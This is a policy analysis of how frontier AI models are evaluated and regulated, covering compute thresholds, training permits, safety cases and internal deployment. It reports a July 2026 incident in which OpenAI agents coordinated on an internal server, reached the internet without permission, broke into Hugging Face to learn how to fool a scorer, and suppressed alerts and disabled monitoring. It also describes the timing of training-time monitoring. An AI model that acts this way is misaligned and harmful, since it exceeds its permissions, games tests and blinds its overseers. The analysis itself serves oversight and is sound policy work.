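In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks to measure how much their results improved with more computing power at the time of use. They raised the token limits far above the usual levels, let the models summarise their earlier work when their memory filled up, and allowed them to submit many answers.

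On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved scores by about 12 percentage points on average. The gain was about as large on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields, when the limit rose from 64,000 to five million. It was close to zero on a medical benchmark and small on two programming benchmarks, whose usual limits were already generous. All ten models that attempted a set of capture-the-flag cybersecurity tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

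Individual models varied a lot around these averages, and the FrontierMath test used only 12 problems. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so a skilled attacker who adapted the setup to one task could probably get better performance from a model than they did.

Newer models tend to benefit more from a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while most later models' scores kept improving. A regulator who gives each new model the same small budget as its predecessor may therefore underestimate how fast capabilities are growing, even though the comparison looks fair.

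Feedback also affects test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they did not. Hackers can often see right away whether a break-in worked, while someone growing cells may wait days to find out. A test without feedback could therefore underestimate a model's danger more in cybersecurity than in biology.

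AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its set of shorter hacking tasks so that it can compare them over time, and it acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that would take an expert more than eight hours. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. If a regulator had been concerned about that sixth task, the test result would have depended on the token limit.

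A law that only requires developers to test their models leaves them free to choose a budget that produces a low score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which would help estimate what both well-funded attackers and people with little money could do with a model. Reporting the range would also make under-elicitation easier to spot, but it can't reveal gains from tools that nobody has invented yet.

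### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

How dangerous a model is in biology depends on what people can do with its advice. Leading models score higher than experts on some written biology tests, but someone who has never worked in a laboratory may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in practice whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The study ran 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

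The tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that laboratories commonly use for research. They knew the goal of each task but received no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). These completion rates alone do not suggest that the models helped, but the AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%) and usually got further in the tasks they did not finish. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success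 less likely, to 2.6 times.

The trial was too small to settle the question because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is good evidence that these models did not make such tasks many times easier for novices, but the models could still have helped by a smaller amount.

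More skilled users might also have got more help from the models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source. On the other hand, the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks, so even a participant who succeeded at all of them would still have been far from able to make a weapon alone.

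The largest limitation is the age of the models. The trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the companies had already released stronger models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. The results also can't show that any model released since is safe.

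The trial is still useful as a check on quicker tests. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns a model's ability to help people with basic technical training, and watching such people work comes much closer to measuring that than a written exam does. But the trial took eight weeks and was published six months after it ended, and few companies would delay a release that long. Regulators will usually have to judge a new model's biological risk from written tests and expert opinion, and use trials of older models to decide how far to trust that evidence.

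### Running out of hard tasks

A test stops being informative when a model can solve nearly all of it. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it solves. If the model fails only a few, the estimate depends heavily on a handful of long tasks.

In January 2026, METR's suite contained 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours, according to METR's (2026) note on its modelling assumptions. METR therefore calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

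The results were already imprecise below that level. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Part of the uncertainty comes from the shape of the curve METR fits to the results. Other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons, the task lengths at which they succeed four times out of five, by up to 100%. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable because some of the errors affect both models in the same way (METR, 2026).

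AISI has the same problem. Only six tasks in its set of shorter hacking tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

A test that has reached its ceiling can still give a lower bound. Knowing that a model's horizon is at least 16 hours is enough to apply a rule with a 10-hour threshold, but not to show that the model is still below 100 hours. Kinniment and colleagues raised the ceiling with METR's longer tasks in November, but testers will have to keep raising it as long as models improve. Long tasks are also slow to build and check, because someone has to spend days on each one to find out how long it takes a person.

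Some critics, including Naam, think these tests exaggerate what models can do. Witkin points out that METR's tasks involve no other agents and rarely punish mistakes. In follow-up work, METR found that models do substantially worse when people judge the quality of the whole result than when a program checks it.

These criticisms matter for dangerous capabilities too. A hacker who makes a careless move on a defended network may lose access, whereas Mythos Preview could carry on in testing. A test that is too easy can therefore overestimate a model, while a small token budget can make the same test underestimate it. Nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out, and the balance probably varies by threat. In METR's earlier work, horizons for tasks that involve using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, so a long software horizon is weak evidence about a model's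 abilities in other fields.

### False assurance or early warning?

Testing may do harm if people treat a clean result as proof of safety, since such a result can have many causes. A company whose model passes a test may relax its safeguards, and customers may use the model less carefully. A regulator that relied on the result would also find it awkward to reverse its decision later. On this view, admitting that nobody knows what a model can do would be better than publishing a reassuring number.

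Tests can catch large jumps in capability even when they miss small ones. Suppose a new model succeeds at a dangerous task in 60% of runs, up from 2% for its predecessor. The chance that ten runs would all fail is about 1 in 10,000. If the rate had risen only to 10%, all ten would fail 35% of the time. Large jumps also leave the least time to prepare, so catching them is valuable even if slow improvements go unnoticed for longer.

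Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a jump that tests caught. It was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and it solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI ran its own tests and doesn't sell models, so it had no commercial reason to exaggerate. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 performs about as well on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. GPT-5.5's similar results are not a reason to doubt that the level is new, since they suggest that two companies reached it at about the same time.

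Tests have also changed a company's decision. OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but shelved the release after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests measured how the model tends to behave rather than how skilled it is. As with capability tests, seeing the model overstep its limits was enough to show a problem, even without knowing exactly how often it did so.

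This case is limited evidence for testing in general. OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself, and outsiders can't check how hard it looked or how much risk it would have accepted. The public also hears more about tests that find something than about tests that miss something. A missed capability may stay unknown until somebody misuses it, or even after that.

The argument about large jumps is strongest in cybersecurity, where testers can run a realistic attack many times in a few days and score the results automatically. In biology, they have to rely on written tests that may be a poor measure of what a novice can do in a laboratory, so the false-assurance objection is stronger there. The objection is also strong for any capability that improves gradually over several models, because each new result looks much like the one before.

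A regulator can limit the damage by treating the two possible results differently. Confirming that a model has a dangerous capability is a good reason to restrict it straight away. A test that finds no such capability justifies less. Its result should apply only to the checkpoint tested, at the budget used, and only until better tools or a newer version make it out of date.

Testers also need harder tasks ready before the next jump in capabilities, because a test can't measure further improvement once a model fully solves it. AISI plans to add simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. A model that attacks these networks too conspicuously could lose its access, as a human intruder would.

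## What can be regulated before and during training?

Before training, there is no model to test, so a regulator has to judge a project by what goes into it, mainly the chips, the amount of computation and the developer's plans. Once training starts, testers can also examine unfinished versions of the model.

### Chip sales and cloud accounts

The earliest point at which regulators can act is the sale of chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues argue that hardware is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide and easy to count, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones.

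A government can see from sales records and export licences who is buying chips and how many. It can refuse a licence, limit the quantity or make sellers report large orders. But a sale reveals almost nothing about what the buyer will train, because the same chips can run a weather forecast or a chatbot, and they may train many models before they wear out. Export controls are therefore better at slowing a whole country's AI development than at stopping one dangerous model, and they don't restrict domestic developers.

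Governments can also lose track of chips after the sale. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) mentions fears that Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached Beijing. Amodei has asked Congress to pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location.

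A customer who can't buy chips may still be able to rent them, so governments can also regulate cloud providers. Amodei also wants to block China's remote access to data centres. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify the amount of computation without seeing the model's design or training data. This protects trade secrets, but the provider doesn't learn what the model is being trained to do. A government could order providers to check identities, report very large jobs and cut off customers who break the rules. A customer could still split a job among several providers, and a developer with its own data centres has no provider to report it.

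### How to count computation

Governments can instead require developers to give notice of large training runs. The usual definition of "large" is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The threshold applies to the total over the whole run, not the speed of the chips. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

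A developer can estimate the total from the model's design. For most language models it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

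An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and in practice they reach 40% of it. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, so they pass 10^25 FLOP after about three days and 10^26 after about 29.

Those two totals are legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The fictional model above would fall under the EU's rule but not California's.

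Regulators can measure a training run's computation before the model has any capabilities, because the developer has to choose a design, collect data and reserve chips in advance, often months ahead. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required companies to report planned and ongoing runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with how they secured the model weights. A regulator who receives such a report can ask questions, demand better security and line up testers, but won't yet know whether the finished model will be able to attack a company's network.

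### A first filter, and a poor measure of danger

Heim and Koessler want to use compute thresholds as a first filter. A model above the threshold would get a closer look, and its restrictions would then depend on tests of its capabilities. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they create. Having that many users is a good reason to check a platform for harm, even though it doesn't prove that the platform is harmful.

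A threshold based on training computation is hard to evade, because a developer that uses less computation with the same methods gets a weaker model. It also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 70 million dollars, before salaries and earlier experiments.

Computation is a much weaker measure of danger. More computation usually lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Lower loss usually means more capability, and more capability usually means more risk, but there are exceptions at every step. If each of these three correlations were 0.8, and the exceptions at each step were independent of those at the others, the correlation between computation and risk would be only 0.8³ ≈ 0.51, and computation would explain about a quarter of the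 variation in risk. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that computation tracks risk well and warns that thresholds based on it may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler agree that computation is a very crude proxy for risk, but reply that a filter doesn't need to be precise if it only selects models for scrutiny. That argument is convincing for a duty to notify or test, where a false alarm burdens a developer fairly little, but it would not justify banning a model because of how much computation it used.

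In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI instead calls for mandatory national rules based on capability. Such rules would target the danger more directly, but there is no capability to measure before training. At the end of November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an option in between. They would base limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report on a Greek technology site. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

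Perplexity is a more direct indicator of capability than computation. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify them. Computation is a cruder measure, but a cloud provider can confirm how much a developer used.

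### Why thresholds go out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that needs C FLOP today will need C ÷ g^t FLOP after t years. The table shows this decline for a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP.

| Years later | FLOP needed if efficiency improves threefold a year | FLOP needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year |
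|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A developer could soon build this model without reaching California's threshold. The model would also fall below the EU's threshold after about 25 months at the slower rate, or 15 months at the faster one.

Nobody knows precisely how fast algorithms are improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is about a 2.8-fold improvement a year (1.8 to 5.3). The study covers models up to 2023 and measures how well they predict text, so it leaves out most improvements in post-training. In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the improvement was about fourfold a year. A range of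 threefold to sixfold a year is therefore reasonable for planning, though the true figure could lie outside it.

Chips also get cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. Together with threefold efficiency gains, this would cut the price of the 70-million-dollar run to about 4 million dollars after two years. With sixfold gains, the price would be about 1 million dollars, which many more organisations could afford.

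The leading companies will mostly stay above a fixed threshold, because the computation in their training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. But the threshold fails for the companies that follow them. A regulator might learn from a large model that a capability is dangerous, then receive no notice two years later when a small company reaches the same capability with a training run below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but it would also cover many harmless models. Heim and Koessler add that regulators may have reason to raise it instead if the models it covers turn out to pose little risk.

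Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that succeed, makes it harder to decide which computation to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, at a time when fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much computation, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. This advice is now out of date because reinforcement learning has become a major stage of training. If the fictional model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training went through an equally large stage of reinforcement learning, its total would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which would put it above California's threshold only if both stages count. California's law counts later training by the developer, and the AI Act's explanatory text also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data.

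Training thresholds don't cover the computation used to run a finished model, although McFadyen and colleagues at AISI found that allowing more of it often raises test scores considerably. Reading or producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the fictional model used 100 million tokens on a single cyberattack, the amount AISI allowed in its simulated network, it would need about 10^20 FLOP, or 1/600,000 of what its pre-training took. A user can therefore get much more out of a finished model with computation far below the level of a training threshold.

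### Permission to train

A training permit would require developers to get the regulator's approval before a run, not just notify it. After reviewing the developer's plans, security and test results for earlier models, the regulator could refuse the permit, limit the size of the run or require better security first. Refusal at this stage costs the developer less than refusal after training, and it avoids the risk that the new model's weights will be stolen.

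The idea gained support from some developers in late 2026. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, reports that the law would also stop companies from training increasingly capable models unless they met matching safety standards. Altman and Brockman want companies to show that their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability, but they leave open how to enforce this. In *Certified Safe*, the study of approval rules, regulators also start their scrutiny before training.

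Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The National reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders consider such delays inadequate and have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would then build powerful AI first.

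The main weakness of a permit is that the decision depends on a forecast. Developers can forecast some things well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the finished model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to predict, because a small improvement at each step of a task can produce a large improvement overall. The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, has 32 steps. Suppose for simplicity that a model has the same chance of success at each step and can't retry. At 90% per step, it would complete the attack about 3% of the time (0.9^32), and at 97%, about 38% of the time. If the developer predicts 97% per step but could be off by two percentage points either way, the chance of a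 complete attack could be anything from 19% to 72%.

Forecasters can reduce this problem by predicting success at individual steps, which changes more smoothly. But Heim and Koessler warn that the right smooth measure is hard to find. Predictions from smaller models are still useful if a regulator makes the developer record them before the training run. If the unfinished model then did much better than predicted, that would be a reason to pause and find out why.

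### Tests at checkpoints

During training, testers can run a checkpoint like any other model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, found that developers typically plan evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

These tests can come too late if they are too far apart. In their first safety policies, OpenAI planned to test its models whenever effective computation (computation adjusted for better methods) doubled, and Anthropic whenever it grew fourfold. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an older forum post, cites evidence that models became able to learn from examples in a prompt as computation grew fivefold. It argues that a dangerous ability could emerge over a threefold increase or less, in which case Anthropic's tests might have come too late.

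Testing at fixed multiples of training compute can also leave long gaps. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at a steady speed and ends with a test. If tests come at every doubling of compute, the previous test is on day 50. If they come at every fourfold increase, it is on day 25, and the model trains for 75 days between tests. A regulator could shorten these gaps by also requiring a test at least every few weeks.

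Testers can infer little about a finished model from a checkpoint's weak results, because later training may remove the causes. Before post-training, for example, a model may fail a test simply because it hasn't learned to follow instructions. Testers can give the checkpoint some quick post-training first, as Heim and Koessler recommend for evaluations in general, but this takes time and may not match what the developer does later.

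Testing itself can also be dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. This shows that a developer can interrupt training to gather evidence, although OpenAI did so after an attack on another company.

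OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models in training. Automated systems look for signs of unauthorised access or data theft, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are then supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Even if this works as planned, a model could have up to an hour to do damage. According to Help Net Security, the monitoring requires about 20% as much computation as the activity it monitors. A government could make such monitoring compulsory, but it would need access to the alerts to know whether the company had acted on them.

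### Who would check a safety case?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and that this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

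A safety case for a training run might claim that the model can't reach the internet. The evidence could include the design of the isolated computers, records of failed attempts to break out, and proof that the alarms work. A reviewer can look for the weakest step in the argument, which is harder to do with a list of test scores. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still at an early stage. OpenAI calls them an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings hard-to-foresee complications. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company.

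The company's own staff would do most of the checking. 卜 describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site. Someone from another team looks for gaps in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the argument, the company must start a plan to pause all affected runs. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversaw its decisions on risk.

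Individual vetoes are a safeguard because one worried executive can stop a training run, but everyone who holds a veto works for a company that loses money when training stops. Outsiders also notice problems that insiders miss. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that METR and the research group Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in October, three weeks after the company had resumed training with tighter security.

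OpenAI's guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to verify a safety case. In November the company named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get checkpoints, source code and training data where an assessment needs them, and METR will focus on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will examine four claims of the kind a safety case has to support, including that training did not reward models for working against their developers and that monitors could detect such behaviour.

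The terms leave OpenAI with considerable control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company can approve an assessment team's members and choose which employees they speak to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher's objection that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

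Even with full access, verifying a safety case takes a lot of work. Apollo is sending six people for four months, about as long as METR's 50% time horizon has recently taken to double. When METR and a partner organisation investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. A regulator that had to approve every large run would need many more qualified people or would have to rely on a few approved auditors.

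Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body could define what a safety case must contain, which would make cases from different companies easier to compare. But a body that developers create may be reluctant to fail one of its founders, so a government agency would still have to check its work or make the final decision. Under the current arrangement, an assessor who finds a serious flaw in a safety case can report it, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop the run.

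## What if a model is dangerous while only its developer uses it?

A developer can use a new model internally as soon as it is useful, and a rule that applies only at release does not cover that use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company published its test results, and some models are never released.

### Theft, rogue agents and successors

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) set out this problem when many safety policies focused on tests before release. Such tests suit cars and toys, whose main risk is to customers after they are sold. An AI model can harm outsiders before its release, because thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals nobody intended.

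Theft is especially hard to guard against. A company can switch a model off to stop its own staff from misusing it, but someone could still steal the weights as long as the file exists. METR therefore considers training a model less reversible than using or releasing it, and wants companies to secure their existing weights before building stronger models.

Agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can have much more freedom inside a company than in the versions customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that staff often use versions that haven't been trained to refuse requests, and that internal models may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging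 Face Hack* (2026), the lawsuit cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

A model can also do harm through the models it helps to build. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, describes two main scenarios, both hypothetical. In one, a company hands much of its AI research to a model with unintended goals. The model could pass those goals on to its successors, and people might lose control of the process before anyone outside the company knew it had begun. In the other, the model does what its owners want, and they use it to gain power that no one can check. Internal use also has a more ordinary effect on the public. As Kwon and Casper point out, it helps determine which models companies release later and how soon.

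Internal use may cause less harm than release, because a company knows who its employees are and can record what they do, whereas a popular model has millions of users. METR accepts that testing before release prevents many harms and is probably necessary. But this testing doesn't protect against theft or a rogue agent, and those dangers grow as companies give more capable models more freedom.

### How four sets of rules treat internal use

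Kwon and Casper compare the EU's AI Act, together with its Code of Practice (detailed commitments that developers can sign), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. In all four, they find unclear scope, assessments that can't keep up with changing models, and authorities that know too little.

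| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | When must the company reassess a model? | What does the authority learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, once the company puts the model to work in the EU | When the company judges that something material has changed | General safety policies and serious incidents; detailed reports only for models on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but some duties depend on "extensive" use, which the law doesn't define | The company sets the criteria, and summarises its assessments every quarter | Confidential summaries without the test data; critical incidents within 15 days |
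| New York's RAISE Act, as of January 2026 | Yes, with the same undefined term, for models with a link to New York | The company sets the criteria, and summarises its assessments every quarter | Confidential summaries, a register of developers; critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Federal bill | Developers must hand over material on request, but the ban on non-compliant deployment covers only release | Before release | Code, training data and weights, if officials know whom to ask |

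The RAISE entries describe the law as it stood when Kwon and Casper reviewed it in January 2026. New York has since finalised the text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the legal news site Mondaq reported in April.

Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal use depends on how several provisions are read together. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. An explanatory passage closes much of this gap by treating a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model that writes a company's software in Europe would therefore probably be covered, though a prototype that the company is only testing might not be. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper think this exemption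 should not cover a model that speeds up commercial development.

Even when a law clearly covers a model, the company may assess one version and use another. Customers want a released product to stay fairly stable, but staff can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. If each working day's changes improve the model by 1%, and the company considers each day's changes too small to report, then after 60 working days, or about three months, the model will be 1.01^60 ≈ 1.8 times as good. A law could prevent this by requiring the company to measure the total change since the last full assessment, rather than each day's change.

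Authorities' lack of information is harder to fix. A regulator can demand documents only from a company it knows the law covers, but it may need those documents to find out whether the company is covered. Officials can learn from New York's register which companies are developing frontier models, but not which models those companies use internally. So few companies can afford to train a leading model that identifying them may be easier than learning that a particular model exists and what its developer is doing with it.

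### Who knew what about the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test case for these rules. Two OpenAI models carried it out during an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, and the model that did most of it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

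| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training began leaving one another messages on an internal server, and some reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around 26 May |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert during a hacking evaluation | OpenAI's response staff traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that the run did not need to stop |
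| 5–7 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted its evaluations | Leaders of the response did not realise how the agents were cooperating |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and, from 11 July, broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder, but OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public knew about the attack, but not who was behind it |
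| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and contact Hugging Face | Both companies saw that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

OpenAI discovered the connection almost by accident, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

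METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI's report says they were looking for answers to the test. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On either account, the agents attacked another company to get a better test score.

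OpenAI could have stopped the model at any point and held some of the evidence from May, but that evidence didn't reach people who understood it. A regulator told only what OpenAI's response leaders believed on 7 July would also have missed the danger. To do better, it would have needed the original alerts and someone able to interpret them.

### Would any rule have helped?

A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the prototype. SB 53 was in force, but a California official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, but not the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to a California State Assembly analysis,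 the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

A lower threshold would not have been enough. If the deadline had run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, California's 15 days would have ended on 4 August and New York's 72 hours on 23 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before either date. If the deadline had run from the alert on 27 June, California's 15 days would have ended on 12 July, during the attack, and New York's 72 hours on 30 June, eleven days before the break-in began. An incident report can come early enough to prevent harm only if companies have to report warning signs before they know how serious those signs are.

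California's quarterly summaries would probably have been no faster. The attack ended 66 days after the first sign on 8 May, so that whole period could have fallen between two summaries. It is also unclear whether testing a prototype counts as "extensive" internal use.

The other rules would have done little more. The RAISE Act had not taken effect. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches at any stage of a model's life, but it is doubtful that the AI Act covers a prototype under test. The federal bill would have let officials ask for information about the model if they had known about it, but its ban on deployment would not have applied. Under the draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in October, the government could have intervened only if it had foreseen far greater damage.

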